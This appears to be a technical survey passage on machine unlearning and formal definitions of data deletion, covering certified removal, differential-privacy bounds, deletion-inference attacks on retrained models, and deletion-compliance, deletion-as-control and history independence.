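Sekhari and colleagues define deletion capacity as the largest number of records an operator can delete while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best achievable, whichever records are deleted. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) adds a second capacity, the number of deletions possible within a fixed computing time. Either is easy to maximise alone, the first by retraining and the second by using a model that ignores all data.

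### Rényi and one-sided bounds

For two distributions P and Q and an order α > 1, the Rényi divergence that Chourasia and Shah use is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where E_Q is the average over outputs drawn from Q. This is an average rather than a limit on every output, and a larger α gives more weight to outputs that are much more likely under P than under Q. *The Unseen Threat* gives the conversion: a divergence of at most ε implies an (ε + log(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ) bound for any δ between 0 and 1. With α = 10 and δ = 0.00001, a divergence of 0.1 becomes an ε of 1.38. The ε in a Rényi certificate is therefore on a different scale from the ε in certified removal.

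Rényi divergence also depends on the order of P and Q, so bounding it in one direction gives only one of the two inequalities. If P is the unlearned model and Q the retrained one, no event can be much more likely after unlearning than after retraining. This is the more important direction for the person who asked for deletion. For example, when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an attacker who can recover a record from 1% of retrained models can recover it from at most about 1.1% of unlearned ones. But under this bound, retraining can still sometimes produce a model that unlearning never does, and anyone who sees that model knows that the operator retrained.

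### From ε to an attacker's success

Suppose an attacker sees one model, which is equally likely to be unlearned or retrained. However it decides, there is some set S of models for which it answers "unlearned". Let p be the probability that it recognises an unlearned model correctly, and q the probability that it recognises a retrained one. The two inequalities then give

p ≤ e^ε(1 − q) + δ  and  q ≤ e^ε(1 − p) + δ.

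Adding them and solving for the average of p and q gives

Pr[correct guess] ≤ (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1).

With δ = 0, this gives the limits already quoted, 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73.1% for ε = 1, and a limit of 95.3% for ε = 3. If only the first inequality holds, the limit rises to 1 − e^(−ε)/2, which is 54.8%, 81.6% and 97.5% for the same values of ε.

S can be any set, so these limits apply to every attacker who sees the released model, whatever the attacker's computing power or method.

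The attacker may start with unequal odds. When δ = 0, seeing the model multiplies the odds by at most e^ε. If the attacker initially thought there was a 1% chance that the model was unlearned, seeing the model could raise this to at most 2.7% when ε = 1, or 16.9% when ε = 3.

The limits on an attacker's correct guesses apply only to the output that the definition covers. In Brimhall and colleagues' game, the attacker receives both an unlearned and a retrained model, which doubles the effective ε. A bound with ε = 1 would then allow the attacker to guess correctly up to 88.1% of the time.

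The attacker in that game also holds the original model, whereas the probabilities in certified removal are averages over every original model that training might have produced. This is another reason the attackers could recognise the certified models in every trial without disproving the certificate.

### Private models that ignore requests

If training is differentially private, the operator can meet the definition of certified removal by leaving the model unchanged, because Train(D) and Train(D without x) are already (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. Guo and colleagues accept this because, they argue, a record the model never memorised doesn't need removing. The model still depends on the record as much as it did before the request, but that dependence was already small.

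The guarantee weakens as more people request deletion. Removing k records one at a time takes k steps, each of which can change a probability by a factor of e^ε, so the bound for the whole group is kε, a property called group privacy. With ε = 0.1 per record, fifty deletions give a bound of 5, which allows an attacker to guess correctly 99.3% of the time. The failure term also grows, to δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), so a δ of 0.00001 becomes 0.014. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, prove the same growth for sequences of unlearning steps, provided the algorithm stores only the model and leaves it unchanged when the request is empty.

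An attacker can come close to this limit with the clinic's noisy count. If one patient with the disease asks for deletion and the clinic leaves the published number unchanged, the best attacker correctly guesses whether the number includes that patient 52.4% of the time. If fifty such patients ask, the best attacker correctly guesses whether it includes the group 95.9% of the time. The clinic could instead subtract one from the noisy number for each of these patients. The result has the same distribution as a noisy recount, so ε is zero for an attacker who sees only the new number, however many patients leave.

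Sekhari and colleagues show that an operator can handle more deletions by using the records in the deletion request. For convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global one, a method that ignores those records allows about n/√d deletions, where n is the number of training records and d the number of parameters. Their method allows about n/d^(1/4). With a million records and 10,000 parameters, the limit rises from 10,000 deletions to 100,000, ignoring constants that depend on the loss. Huang and Canonne found the exact rate for methods based on differential privacy alone, nεα/√(d log(1/δ)), where α is the drop in accuracy the operator accepts.

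An operator who expects many deletion requests can train with a smaller ε per record, but this lowers accuracy. Guo and colleagues tested this on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with a budget for ten deletions. At a total ε of about 0.1, a fully private neural network classified only 22.7% of the digits correctly. Accuracy rose to 71.2% when they used a private network only to extract features and put a linear classifier with certified removal on top. Deletion requests changed only the linear classifier, and the feature extractor stayed the same.

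### A Newton step with added noise

The method of Sekhari and colleagues makes a single correction, which moves the model towards the one retraining would have produced. Let f(w, z) be the loss of a model with parameters w on a record z. They make three assumptions about f: it curves upwards by at least λ in every direction (strong convexity), its gradient has length at most L, and its second derivatives change at a rate of at most M. The operator deletes a forget set F of m records as follows.

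1. During training, it finds the parameters ŵ that minimise the average loss over all n records. It also stores H, the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of that average loss at ŵ.
2. When a request arrives, it removes the deleted records' contribution to the curvature: Ĥ = (nH − Σ ∇²f(ŵ, z))/(n − m), where the sum runs over F.
3. It takes one Newton step: w̄ = ŵ + Ĥ⁻¹ Σ ∇f(ŵ, z)/(n − m), where the sum again runs over F.
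4. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of w̄ and releases the result.

The third step works because the gradients of all n records sum to zero at the minimum. The gradient of the retain set is therefore the negative of the gradient of the forget set, so the operator can compute it without the retained records. Newton's method approximates the loss with a quadratic function and moves to the minimum of that function.

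For the numbers 7, 4 and 12 with loss ½(w − z)², training gives their average, 7.67. The gradient for Alice's 7 is 0.67, and the second derivatives for the two remaining numbers sum to 2, so the step adds 0.67/2 = 0.33. The result is 8, the average of Bob's 4 and Carol's 12. The step is exact because the loss is quadratic. Guo and colleagues point out that it is also exact for least-squares regression, which therefore achieves ε = 0 without noise.

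For other losses, such as that of logistic regression, the curvature changes between the old minimum and the new one, so the step misses slightly. Sekhari and colleagues prove that w̄ lies within

γ = 2ML²m²/(λ³n²)

of the retrained parameters. They set σ to the minimum that the earlier formula for certified deep unlearning gives, with γ in place of Δ. Suppose L = M = 1, λ = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and ten people ask for deletion. With 100,000 training records, σ is about 0.0001. With 1,000 records it is about 0.97, enough to overwhelm many linear models.

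The operator has to fix σ in advance for the largest number of deletions it will accept. If σ depended on the size of each request, an empty request would get no noise, and the reference would be easy to recognise.

Guo and colleagues also use a Newton step, but add the noise during training, as a random linear term b·w in the loss. After a deletion, the parameters don't quite minimise the loss on the retain set, and some gradient u remains. But they exactly minimise the same loss with b − u in place of b. If the spread of b is much larger than u, b and b − u are almost equally likely, so an attacker cannot reliably tell that anything is left over. To keep ε fixed over many deletions, the operator adds up the bounds on u and retrains when the total exceeds a budget.

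They tested the method on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, using a million images, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. The model could handle more than 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. The certificate covered only a linear classifier, whose input features came from a network trained on public images.

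"Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models" estimates the leftover gradient from the actual data, because the worst-case formula was several orders of magnitude too high. This estimate was still well above the true value, so the method probably retrains earlier than it has to. On handwritten 3s and 8s, oddly shaped digits needed the largest corrections, so removing an unusual record tends to use up more of the budget for leftover gradient than removing a typical one.

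### Which assumptions fail for deep networks

The proof requires a loss with a single minimum. The loss of a deep network has many, as the parameter settings (3, 2) and (6, 1) from the earlier example show, and retraining may end in one far from the original. The loss may also be flat in some directions, which leaves the Newton step undefined, or curve downwards, in which case the step may move towards higher loss.

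The other assumptions are also hard to satisfy. Nobody knows useful values of L and M for a large network. If the network uses the common activation function max(0, x), its gradient can jump, so no finite M exists. Developers also usually stop training before reaching a minimum, so the gradients of the forget set and retain set do not cancel. And a network with ten million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁴ entries, which is impractical to store or invert.

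Guo and colleagues state that their method does not support non-convex losses. Zhang and colleagues extended the Newton step to deep networks by keeping the parameters within a bounded region during training. This limits how far apart two models can be, but a limit based on the size of the region can be very loose and require a lot of noise.

*The Unseen Threat* compares several methods on image classifiers, including some that are certified when their assumptions hold. One of these is noisy gradient descent, which continues training on the retain set while adding noise to each update. On CIFAR-10 it reached 90.7% test accuracy, compared with 93.3% for retraining. A membership inference attack classified 22.5% of the forget set as unseen in training when applied to the retrained model, but only 3.7% when applied to the unlearned one.

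If δ is negligible, these failure rates imply that ε must be at least ln(22.5/3.7), or about 1.8, for a bound between the two kinds of model to hold. This rules out a small ε relative to ordinary retraining, but it doesn't contradict a certificate whose reference model is also trained with noise. The failure rates are averages over three runs.

The same comparison includes certified removal on a smaller task with 1,000 training images. Test accuracy was 91.8%, against 94.8% for retraining. The attack failed on 58.2% of the forget set, compared with 27.0% for the retrained model, which implies an ε of at least 0.77. The difference here was in the other direction, because the forgotten examples looked less like training data after certified removal than after retraining.

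### Does a negligible ε destroy utility?

An ε of 0.1 allows an advantage that would count as a break in a cryptographic game, so an operator using differential privacy to meet Brimhall and colleagues' definition needs a far smaller ε. In their construction, the operator adds noise to the model's answers. When someone requests a deletion, the operator keeps the same model and draws fresh noise. They state that this passes the black-box game if and only if δ is negligible and ε is at most ln(1 + negl(λ)), which is itself negligible.

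They then argue that such a model must be useless. Because the attacker chooses the forget set, the unlearned model has to resemble a retrained one even if the attacker deletes almost all the data. A model retrained on nothing is no better than an untrained one. Since the operator's model never changes, the original must be equally useless.

Group privacy multiplies ε by the number of records removed. If a dataset has a million records and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰ per record, the bound for removing all of them is about 0.000001, so the model can hardly depend on its training data. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 100,000, which places no practical limit on what the model can learn.

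The "only if" part of their theorem is too strong. An (ε, δ) bound is an upper limit, so an algorithm that satisfies it with ε = 1 may also satisfy it with ε = 0. For that part to hold, ε has to be the smallest value for which the bound is true.

The collapse also occurs only if the operator ignores the deletion request. The nearest-neighbour classifier and the clinic's exact count both achieve ε = 0 and remain fully useful, because the operator removes the records people ask it to delete. A negligible ε therefore rules out useful models under differential privacy, but not under certified removal.

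Brimhall and colleagues limit their result to noise on the answers and say that it need not apply when the training algorithm is private. This is right if the operator also uses the forget set to update the model. But if the operator returns a privately trained model unchanged, group privacy leads to the same collapse.

They also assume that the attacker can ask any polynomial number of questions, each of which may reveal a little more. A service that limits the number of questions can add less noise to each answer, but they consider such a limit impractical for unlearning.

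### Knowledge near forgotten examples

*The Unseen Threat* reports that an unlearned model may still recognise slightly altered copies of forgotten images that a retrained model gets wrong. The experiments compared one unlearned model with one retrained model on 100 copies of each forgotten image, each with small random changes. An image has "residual knowledge" if the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy on its copies to the retrained model's is above 1. On CIFAR-10, with changes of size about 0.03, more than 7% of forgotten images had residual knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set left ratios almost as high as the original model's.

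An (ε, δ) bound on the models also covers tests on altered images, because changing an image at random and checking the model's label is a calculation on the model. If δ = 0, the probability of a correct label after unlearning is at most e^ε times the probability after retraining. However, both probabilities are averages over many runs of training and unlearning.

The experiment compares individual models, but the bound applies to the distributions they are drawn from. Suppose retraining produces model A or model B with equal probability, and A recognises 90% of the altered copies while B recognises 60%. An exact unlearning algorithm also produces A or B with equal probability. In a quarter of comparisons, the unlearned model will be A and the retrained one B, so the ratio of their recognition rates will be 1.5 even though ε = δ = 0. The paper is therefore wrong to conclude that exact unlearning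 rules out disagreement.

The paper also presents a proof that disagreement is inevitable, but the proof assumes that the two models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. Even then, the probability it gives is at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), or about 0.003% for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

The experiments may still have found real traces of the forgotten data, especially for methods without a certificate, which have no bound to contradict. Checking this would require comparing the retrained model with a second one trained independently on the same retain set. The paper instead assigns the retrained model a ratio of exactly 1, the result of comparing it with itself. To contradict a certificate with δ = 0, the unlearned models' average recognition rate over many runs would have to exceed e^ε times that of the retrained models.

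The paper's remedy, RURK, fine-tunes the model to misclassify altered copies of forgotten images. On CIFAR-10 it kept test accuracy at 92.6%, close to the 93.3% of retraining. But RURK is designed only to keep the ratio from rising above 1, and with larger alterations it pushed the ratio well below 1. This satisfies a one-sided bound but can violate a two-sided one, because the model may classify these images correctly too rarely.

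## Leaving no trace: comparison with a world where the data never arrived

The definitions so far apply to a model. A real service also keeps files, indexes and logs, and other people have usually seen some of its output before anyone asks for deletion. Garg and colleagues therefore proposed deletion-compliance, a definition for the whole service. It requires that after a deletion, everything look as if the data had never arrived.

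### The legal motive

Garg and colleagues wrote the definition for operators who want to comply with erasure laws but cannot check whether their systems do. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is one lawful basis for processing personal data (Article 6), and people may withdraw it at any time (Article 7). Under certain conditions, they can also demand erasure "without undue delay" (Article 17). Section 1798.105 of the California Consumer Privacy Act gives consumers the right to have a business delete the personal information it has collected from them.

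Neither law settles what deletion means for data the operator has already processed. Under Article 7, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, which suggests the operator may keep the results. But those results may include a model that has memorised the data.

Garg and colleagues caution that their definition does not restate either law, since the laws are vague and the definition leaves out some aspects of real systems. It is also stricter in one respect than the GDPR, which they read as requiring an operator to delete the data itself but not what the operator has derived from it. They offer the definition as one possible interpretation of the laws and as an option for future ones.

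### The real and ideal executions

The definition has three parties:

- The data collector, X, is the service.
- The deletion requester, Y, is the user, or group of users, whose data the service has to delete.
- The environment, Z, is everyone else, including other users and attackers.

In the real execution, Y sends data to X and, by the end of the execution, has asked X to delete all of it. Z can use the service in any way and can tell Y what to send and when. In the ideal execution, which is the reference world, X and Z run the same programs but Y sends nothing.

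Let state be the contents of the collector's working memory at the end, and let view be everything Z has sent and received, together with its random choices. The service is deletion-compliant if, for every efficient Y and Z and every distinguisher D,

|Pr[D(state, view) = 1 in the real execution] − Pr[D(state, view) = 1 in the ideal execution]| ≤ negl(λ).

This is the statistical version, in which D has unlimited computing power. Limiting D to polynomial time gives the computational version, and replacing negl(λ) with zero gives the perfect one.

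D receives the state and the view together because the two can reveal a secret that neither reveals alone. Suppose Alice sends a secret bit m in the real execution, and the service encrypts it with the one-bit cipher described earlier, keeps the fair key bit k and publishes the ciphertext c. In the ideal execution Alice is silent, and the service keeps a random k and publishes an unrelated random c. Taken alone, k and c are each a fair coin flip in both executions. But D holds both bits and can check whether they combine to give m, which happens every time in the real execution and only half the time in the ideal one.

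### Traces outside the model

Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one does not cover how the operator stores its data. The gap that an erased file leaves in memory can reveal the file's size and, if the server keeps each user's files together, whose file it was. The ideal execution has no gap, so a server that leaves one fails the definition.

Common remedies leave similar traces, as Godin and Lamontagne (2022) point out in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*. Overwriting a file with zeros does not hide its size or location. An operator can instead encrypt each file with its own key and destroy the key, but the unreadable file still takes up space.

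The definition also covers messages to third parties. A compliant service cannot sell or share a user's data, because the recipient is part of Z and would have received nothing in the ideal execution. Garg and colleagues give a conditional version for companies that rent storage. It guarantees deletion as long as the storage provider also handles deletions properly. This resembles the duty in Article 17 for an operator that has made data public to take reasonable steps to tell other operators about an erasure request. Godin and Lamontagne object that the conditional version relies on the environment behaving well, although the definition otherwise treats the environment as an attacker.

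### Why the requester may not talk to the environment

Suppose a service gives each user a pseudonym by scrambling the user's identity with a secret key. Alice registers as "alice" and receives the pseudonym "q7x". She then opens a second account with "q7x" as her identity, and asks the service to delete only the first account. Even if the service erases that account completely, it still stores "q7x" and the key, so it can unscramble "q7x" to recover "alice". The service could not have known that the two accounts were connected.

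Garg and colleagues consider it unreasonable to blame the service for this, so they exclude the case with two rules. Y must ask the service to delete everything Y sends it, and Y may not send messages to Z. If Y opened both accounts, the first rule requires it to request the deletion of both. If Z opened the second one, Z would have needed to learn the pseudonym from Y, which the second rule forbids.

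*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason for keeping Y from talking to Z. Most useful services acknowledge the data they receive, so Y can tell whether its messages arrive. If Y could tell Z, Z's view would differ between the two executions however well the service deleted Y's data.

### Why the collector is honest

The definition assumes that the service actually runs the program being analyzed. A dishonest operator could keep a secret copy of the data, and no operator can prove to users that it hasn't, except in special settings, such as when its storage is limited. Garg and colleagues intend the definition to help a well-meaning operator find mistakes in its own design, and Z represents an attacker who would exploit them.

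Cohen, Smith and colleagues found a gap in this model. The model lets the service reread its random bits without counting them as part of its state. A service could therefore encrypt its memory with those bits as the key and delete nothing, and D would see only ciphertext. They close the gap by letting the service read each random bit only once. To use a bit again, the service has to store it in memory, where D can see it.

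### A storage service that complies

Garg and colleagues prove that a simple storage service meets the statistical version. It works as follows.

1. When a user stores a value under a name, the service draws a random string of λ bits, stores the value under the name and the string together, and sends the string to the user.
2. To retrieve the value, the user has to supply both the name and the string.
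3. To delete the value, the user supplies both again, and the service removes the entry.

The service keeps the entries in a history-independent data structure, whose layout in memory depends only on its current contents, not on how they came about. It erases everything else about a message as soon as the message has been processed.

To see or change Y's entries, Z would have to guess one of Y's strings. If the strings have 128 bits, the probability that a billion guesses include any particular one is about 2⁻⁹⁸. If Z guesses none of them, it gets the same answers in both executions and therefore performs the same operations. Since Y has deleted all its entries, the final contents are also the same, and history independence ensures that the layout is too.

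The service would need the random string even if nobody could retrieve stored data. Without it, an attacker could store a record under Alice's name. If Alice later asked for deletion, the service would remove the attacker's record as well, and anyone inspecting the memory could tell that she had made a request. A password chosen by Alice would not prevent this, because the definition must hold even when Z tells Y exactly what to send.

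### Trained models and summaries

Garg and colleagues also describe a service that trains a model and then uses an exact unlearning algorithm for each deletion. The timing of the training can reveal whether Y took part. If the service always trains when it receives its thousandth record, Z can submit 999 records, and the service will have a model only if Y submitted one too. To limit this leak, the service chooses the number of records that triggers training at random between λ and 2λ. Y's record then has about a 1/λ chance of triggering the training, or 0.1% if λ is 1,000.

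This probability is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, so the service does not strictly meet the definition. Garg and colleagues prove that its error, the largest difference any D can achieve, is at most about 1/λ for one deletion. They also prove a bound of about ε + 1/λ for a service that publishes an ε-differentially private summary and leaves it unchanged after a deletion.

Godin and Lamontagne note that the service with the trained model doesn't let the public query the model. If it did, the model's answers before the deletion could depend on Y's record, and Z's view would include those answers. So exact unlearning is not enough for a chatbot or any other model that people use before the deletion request arrives.

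### Several requesters

If the error for one deletion is at most ε, the error for k deletions is at most kε, provided that what the requesters send, and when, does not depend on the service's replies. Garg and colleagues call such requesters oblivious. People who answer a survey independently of one another are an example.

The proof silences the requesters one at a time, treating the others as part of the environment, and each step changes the outcome by at most ε. The requesters have to be oblivious because if the others needed to see replies to the one being silenced, they could not be treated as part of the environment. The same reasoning shows that two compliant services running side by side are compliant together.

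As with group privacy, the bound is useful for many deletions only if the error per deletion is very small. For a private summary with ε = 0.1, the bound reaches 1 within ten deletions and no longer guarantees anything.

### Secrecy before deletion

Cohen, Smith and colleagues call this definition "deletion-as-confidentiality" and object mainly that it requires secrecy even for people who never ask for deletion. The service can't know in advance who will ask, so it can't safely show anyone's data to anyone else. The definition therefore rules out a public bulletin board, because other users see Alice's post in the real execution but not in the ideal one. It also rules out publishing the exact sum, because Z sees the total of 23 only if Alice took part.

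Godin and Lamontagne show that a service can fail by leaking a single bit. In their example, a service gives each new user a random token and reports whether the number of current users is odd or even. If Y registers first, Z is the second user and receives "even". If Y is silent, Z is the first and receives "odd". Once Y has deleted its account, the memory holds one random token and a count of 1 in both executions. The service retains nothing about Y, but it fails because its earlier answer to Z depended on whether Y had registered.

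Garg and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that a service cannot delete copies it has already given to others. Godin and Lamontagne consider this a design choice and argue that deletion and privacy are separate requirements. The strict definition matches what users expect of private file storage, but it makes little sense for a bulletin board, where people post messages for others to read and may later want the service to stop displaying them.

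### Hiding which record was deleted

Garg and colleagues mention a possible relaxation, in which the service may reveal that it has deleted something but not what it deleted. Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022) developed this idea in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*. They compare it to a redacted document, where a reader can see that text is missing but not what it said.

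In their definition, Z chooses two records, e₀ and e₁, and Y adds both to the training data. Y then asks the service to delete e₀ in one world and e₁ in the other. The service is weakly deletion-compliant with error ε if no efficient Z can tell the two worlds apart with an advantage of more than ε. Z sees only the model's answers, before and after the deletion, and never the service's memory. (Godin and Lamontagne use the name "weak deletion-compliance" for a different definition.)

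A service that meets the original definition also meets this one with at most twice the error, because Z's view in each world is close to what it would be if Y were silent.

### Attacks on retrained models

Gao and colleagues also tested how much an attacker can learn by querying a model before and after a deletion. They retrained from scratch for every deletion, so the attacks exploit the retraining standard itself rather than flaws in a particular unlearning method.

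In their deletion-inference game, the attacker receives two random training records and must identify which one the operator deleted. The attack picks the record whose loss increased more after the deletion. If training minimises the total loss exactly, the deleted record's loss cannot fall. Retraining minimises the total loss on the remaining records, so that total cannot rise. But the original model already had the lowest possible total loss on all the records, so the deleted record's loss must rise by at least as much as the others' combined loss falls.

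They played the game 1,000 times in each setting. For linear regression on two small datasets, of house prices and of diabetes progression, the attacker was right 99.8% of the time. For small neural networks on the same data, the figures were 80.4% and 72.2%. The results for classifiers varied more:

| Model | Iris flowers | Wine | Breast cancer | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 88.3% | 80.8% | 69.1% | 72.9% |
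| Support vector machine | 70.5% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 72.3% |
| Random forest | 89.2% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 89.9% |
| Decision tree | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neural network | 92.9% | 54.2% | 83.5% | 62.5% |

Guessing would succeed 50% of the time, so the neural network trained on the wine data revealed very little. Most of these datasets have only a few hundred records, which gives each record more influence than in a large dataset. But the attack also identified most deletions from image classifiers trained on at least 15,000 pictures, even when the operator deleted 100 pictures at once.

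Other attacks reconstruct the deleted record without being given any candidates. One targets the nearest-neighbour classifier, which passes the game of Brimhall and colleagues perfectly. Gao and colleagues trained it to recognise which of 30 languages a handwritten character came from. The attacker submits its own images to the classifier before and after the deletion and keeps those whose label changed, since the deleted image must have been their nearest neighbour. It then builds a new image by setting each pixel to the majority value among the images it kept. This reconstructed 40 of 100 deleted images. The classifier assigned the correct language to 35 of those reconstructions, but to only one of the images from a similar attack that did not use the deletion.

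The attack on a trigram language model, which predicts each word from the two before it, recovered the exact deleted sentence 97.3% of the time. The attacker looks for three-word sequences whose probability fell after the deletion and joins the ones that overlap. For example, "the patient has", "patient has severe" and "has severe asthma" give "the patient has severe asthma". The training text had about 10,000 distinct words, so checking every sequence takes around a trillion queries to each version of the model, far more than a real service would answer. The attack also relies on the model's direct use of word counts, so the result does not apply to modern language models.

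An attacker can also estimate a deleted label, such as the price of a known house, by extrapolation. If h is the original model's prediction and h′ is the retrained model's, the estimate is h + c(h − h′) for some positive number c. In the earlier example, deleting Alice's 7 raised the average from 7⅔ to 8. With c = 2, the estimate is 7⅔ + 2(7⅔ − 8), which is 7. On the house prices, the estimate had an average error of 7.1, compared with 21.9 for the better of the two models' predictions. The extrapolation used the best c for that dataset, which a real attacker would have to estimate from similar data.

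### What the weaker version still forbids

A service that meets the weaker definition with a small error would resist all of these attacks. However, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues point out that the definition still rules out the exact sum and the bulletin board. If Z chooses the records 7 and 4, the total falls from 23 to 16 in one world and to 19 in the other. On a bulletin board, Z can see which post has disappeared.

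The weaker definition also still requires secrecy for a record that nobody has deleted. After the deletion, the training data contains e₁ in one world and e₀ in the other, so an attacker who never saw the original model could win by working out which of the two remains. If the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the two records have different labels and lie far from all the others, the attacker only has to query the model at one of them.

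Gao and colleagues note that differential privacy with strong enough parameters would satisfy their definition, though it requires more training data and computation. They leave open whether a less demanding method exists.

Comparing the two worlds does not alone require the service to delete anything. If a service ignored every request and kept its original model, Z would get the same answers in both worlds and have no advantage. Gao and colleagues exclude this by separately specifying that the service removes the record and answers from a model trained on the remaining data. Under the original definition, D would find the record in the service's memory.

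## Deletion after the data has been used: simulatable deletion and deletion-as-control

A bulletin board is useful only if other people read what Alice posts. By the time she asks for deletion, they may have lawfully quoted her message, answered it or acted on it. Under Garg and colleagues' definition, any such trace is a failure. Two later definitions allow these earlier effects and restrict only what the service keeps after the deletion.

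### Keeping only what others already saw

Godin and Lamontagne keep the service X, the requester Y and the environment Z, but they drop the ideal execution and let Y communicate freely with Z. Once Y has deleted everything, a simulator must produce a memory state from the messages that Z exchanged with the service. The service passes if a distinguisher who also holds Z's messages has at most a negligible advantage in telling the simulated memory from the real one. The memory then contains nothing about Y that Z had not already received. They call this weak deletion-compliance, but Cohen, Smith and colleagues call it simulatable deletion, which avoids confusion with the definition by Gao and colleagues.

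The service that tells new users whether the number of users is odd or even fails Garg and colleagues' definition but satisfies this one. The simulator goes through Z's messages in order, adds a token to a list whenever Z registered, removes one whenever Z closed an account, and outputs the list and its length. After Y has left, the real service holds the same list and length, unless Z guessed one of Y's random tokens.

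Godin and Lamontagne also prove that secrecy separates the two definitions. If a service has error ε₁ under their definition, and Z's view changes by at most ε₂ when Y stays silent, then its error under Garg and colleagues' stricter definition is at most 2(ε₁ + ε₂). Conversely, a service that meets the stricter definition also meets Godin and Lamontagne's if its random choices either never affect its messages or are easy to compute from them.

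Without the secrecy requirement, the definition extends more easily to many requesters. The error for k deletions is at most 2k times the error for one, even if the requesters react to the service's replies and to each other.

### Too weak for some services, too strict for others

A service can satisfy Godin and Lamontagne's definition without deleting anything if it sends its whole memory to everyone who contacts it, because the simulator can then copy the memory from Z's messages. Godin and Lamontagne acknowledge this and say their definition is meant for honest operators.

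Cohen, Smith and colleagues object that ordinary services can use the same loophole. A bulletin board that records which posts other people have read is allowed to keep those posts forever, since their text is among the messages Z received. The board that Godin and Lamontagne analyse has to delete Alice's posts only because it keeps no such record. The simulator has to work for every Z, including one that never opens the board and so never receives her posts.

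The definition can also reject a service that does delete. Suppose a service draws a random number x for each user, stores it, and sends the user y = f(x), where f is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. When a user sends back y, the service finds x and erases it. After Alice leaves, the memory still holds Bob's x, as it should. An efficient simulator is given only Bob's y and cannot recover x from it, so the service fails. Godin and Lamontagne accept this and suggest that the user choose x instead.

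### Replaying everyone else's messages

Cohen, Smith and colleagues use a different comparison in their definition, deletion-as-control. Their three-step test determines whether the service could have reached its present state from the other users' messages alone.

1. Draw the service's random bits R, and run the service with Y and Z until Y has asked for deletion and the service has processed the request. Record the messages q that Z sent to the service, and the service's final state.
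2. Give q, R and the state to a simulator, which outputs new random bits R′.
3. Start the same service afresh with R′ and send it the messages in q, in the same order, whatever it replies. Y takes no part. Call the final state of this run state′.

The service satisfies (ε, δ)-deletion-as-control if there is a simulator for which R′ and R are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable and state′ equals state with probability at least 1 − δ.

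Suppose Alice posts "I'm moving to Oslo" on a bulletin board. Bob reads her post and writes his own, "Alice is moving to Oslo". The board then deletes Alice's post at her request, leaving only Bob's in memory. In the replay, Bob's request to read the board returns an empty page, but the replay sends his post anyway. The memory again contains only Bob's post, so the board passes with ε = δ = 0.

Bob now quotes a message that nobody posted. The definition allows this because it requires only that the service's memory follow from Z's messages, not that those messages make sense in a world without Alice. If the board had kept Alice's post, the real run would end with two posts in memory and the replay with one, so the board would fail the definition. It would fail even if it kept only posts that others had read, because the replay repeats Bob's request to read but not the board's answer.

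The board must also avoid numbering its posts in order. Otherwise, Bob's post would be number 2 in the real run and number 1 in the replay, and the missing number in the real run would reveal Alice's deleted post. Random labels solve this problem. Suppose the board drew 512 for Alice's post and 874 for Bob's. The simulator removes 512 from the sequence of random labels, so Bob's post also gets 874 in the replay. The remaining labels are still independent and uniformly random, so R′ has the same distribution as R.

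The condition on R′ prevents the simulator from picking whatever randomness makes the states match. A service might normally fill part of its memory with a random 128-bit string, but secretly store Alice's record there after she asks for deletion. Without the condition, the simulator could make the states match by setting those bits of R′ to her record. If her record were the same in every run, R′ would contain it every time, whereas R would contain it with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

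The definition restricts the service's memory as well as its later behaviour. Otherwise, a service could keep Alice's record, behave for years as if it had none, and then publish it.

Neither definition gives Alice any power over Bob's copy. Godin and Lamontagne point out that a formal definition can cover only data that the requester can show is hers, so it does not help someone whose intimate photographs another person uploaded. Cohen, Smith and colleagues add that none of these definitions can express partial removal, which makes information harder to find without deleting it. For example, Google removes a result from searches for a person's name but leaves it in other searches, so a determined searcher can still find it.

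### History independence

A service that erases a record may still fail to meet a formal definition of deletion because of how it arranges its memory. Many databases use hash tables, which store each entry at a position calculated from its key. When a user deletes an entry, the software usually marks its position with a "tombstone". Anyone who inspects the memory can see that an entry was deleted and learn something about its key from the tombstone's position. A sorted list leaves no such trace, because its layout depends only on the entries it currently holds.

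History independence means that the probability of each memory layout depends only on what the data structure currently contains, whichever operations led to those contents. The strong version requires this for every starting layout, so it also protects against someone who inspects the memory more than once.

History independence alone does not guarantee deletion, because the contents may still depend on the deleted user. For example, suppose a service stores only the most recent message. Bob posts, Alice's post replaces his, and Alice then asks for deletion. Without Alice, the service would still hold Bob's message, which it no longer has. Cohen, Smith and colleagues therefore also require logical deletion, which means that deleting a user must leave the same contents as removing all of that user's operations from the history. A service with both properties satisfies deletion-as-control,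 with the same ε and δ as its history independence. Godin and Lamontagne prove a similar result for simulatable deletion.

Exact unlearning is history independence with the training data as the contents and the model as the memory layout. Adding Alice's record and later deleting it leaves the same contents as never adding it, so the unlearned model must have the same distribution as one retrained without the record. Allowing an (ε, δ) difference between the two distributions gives the approximate definitions.

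Cohen, Smith and colleagues argue that the existing definitions of unlearning are all weakened forms of history independence. For instance, Ginart and colleagues assume that all the data arrives at once and that only deletions follow. The definition from Neel and colleagues applies to the published model but not to everything the operator stores.

### Four services

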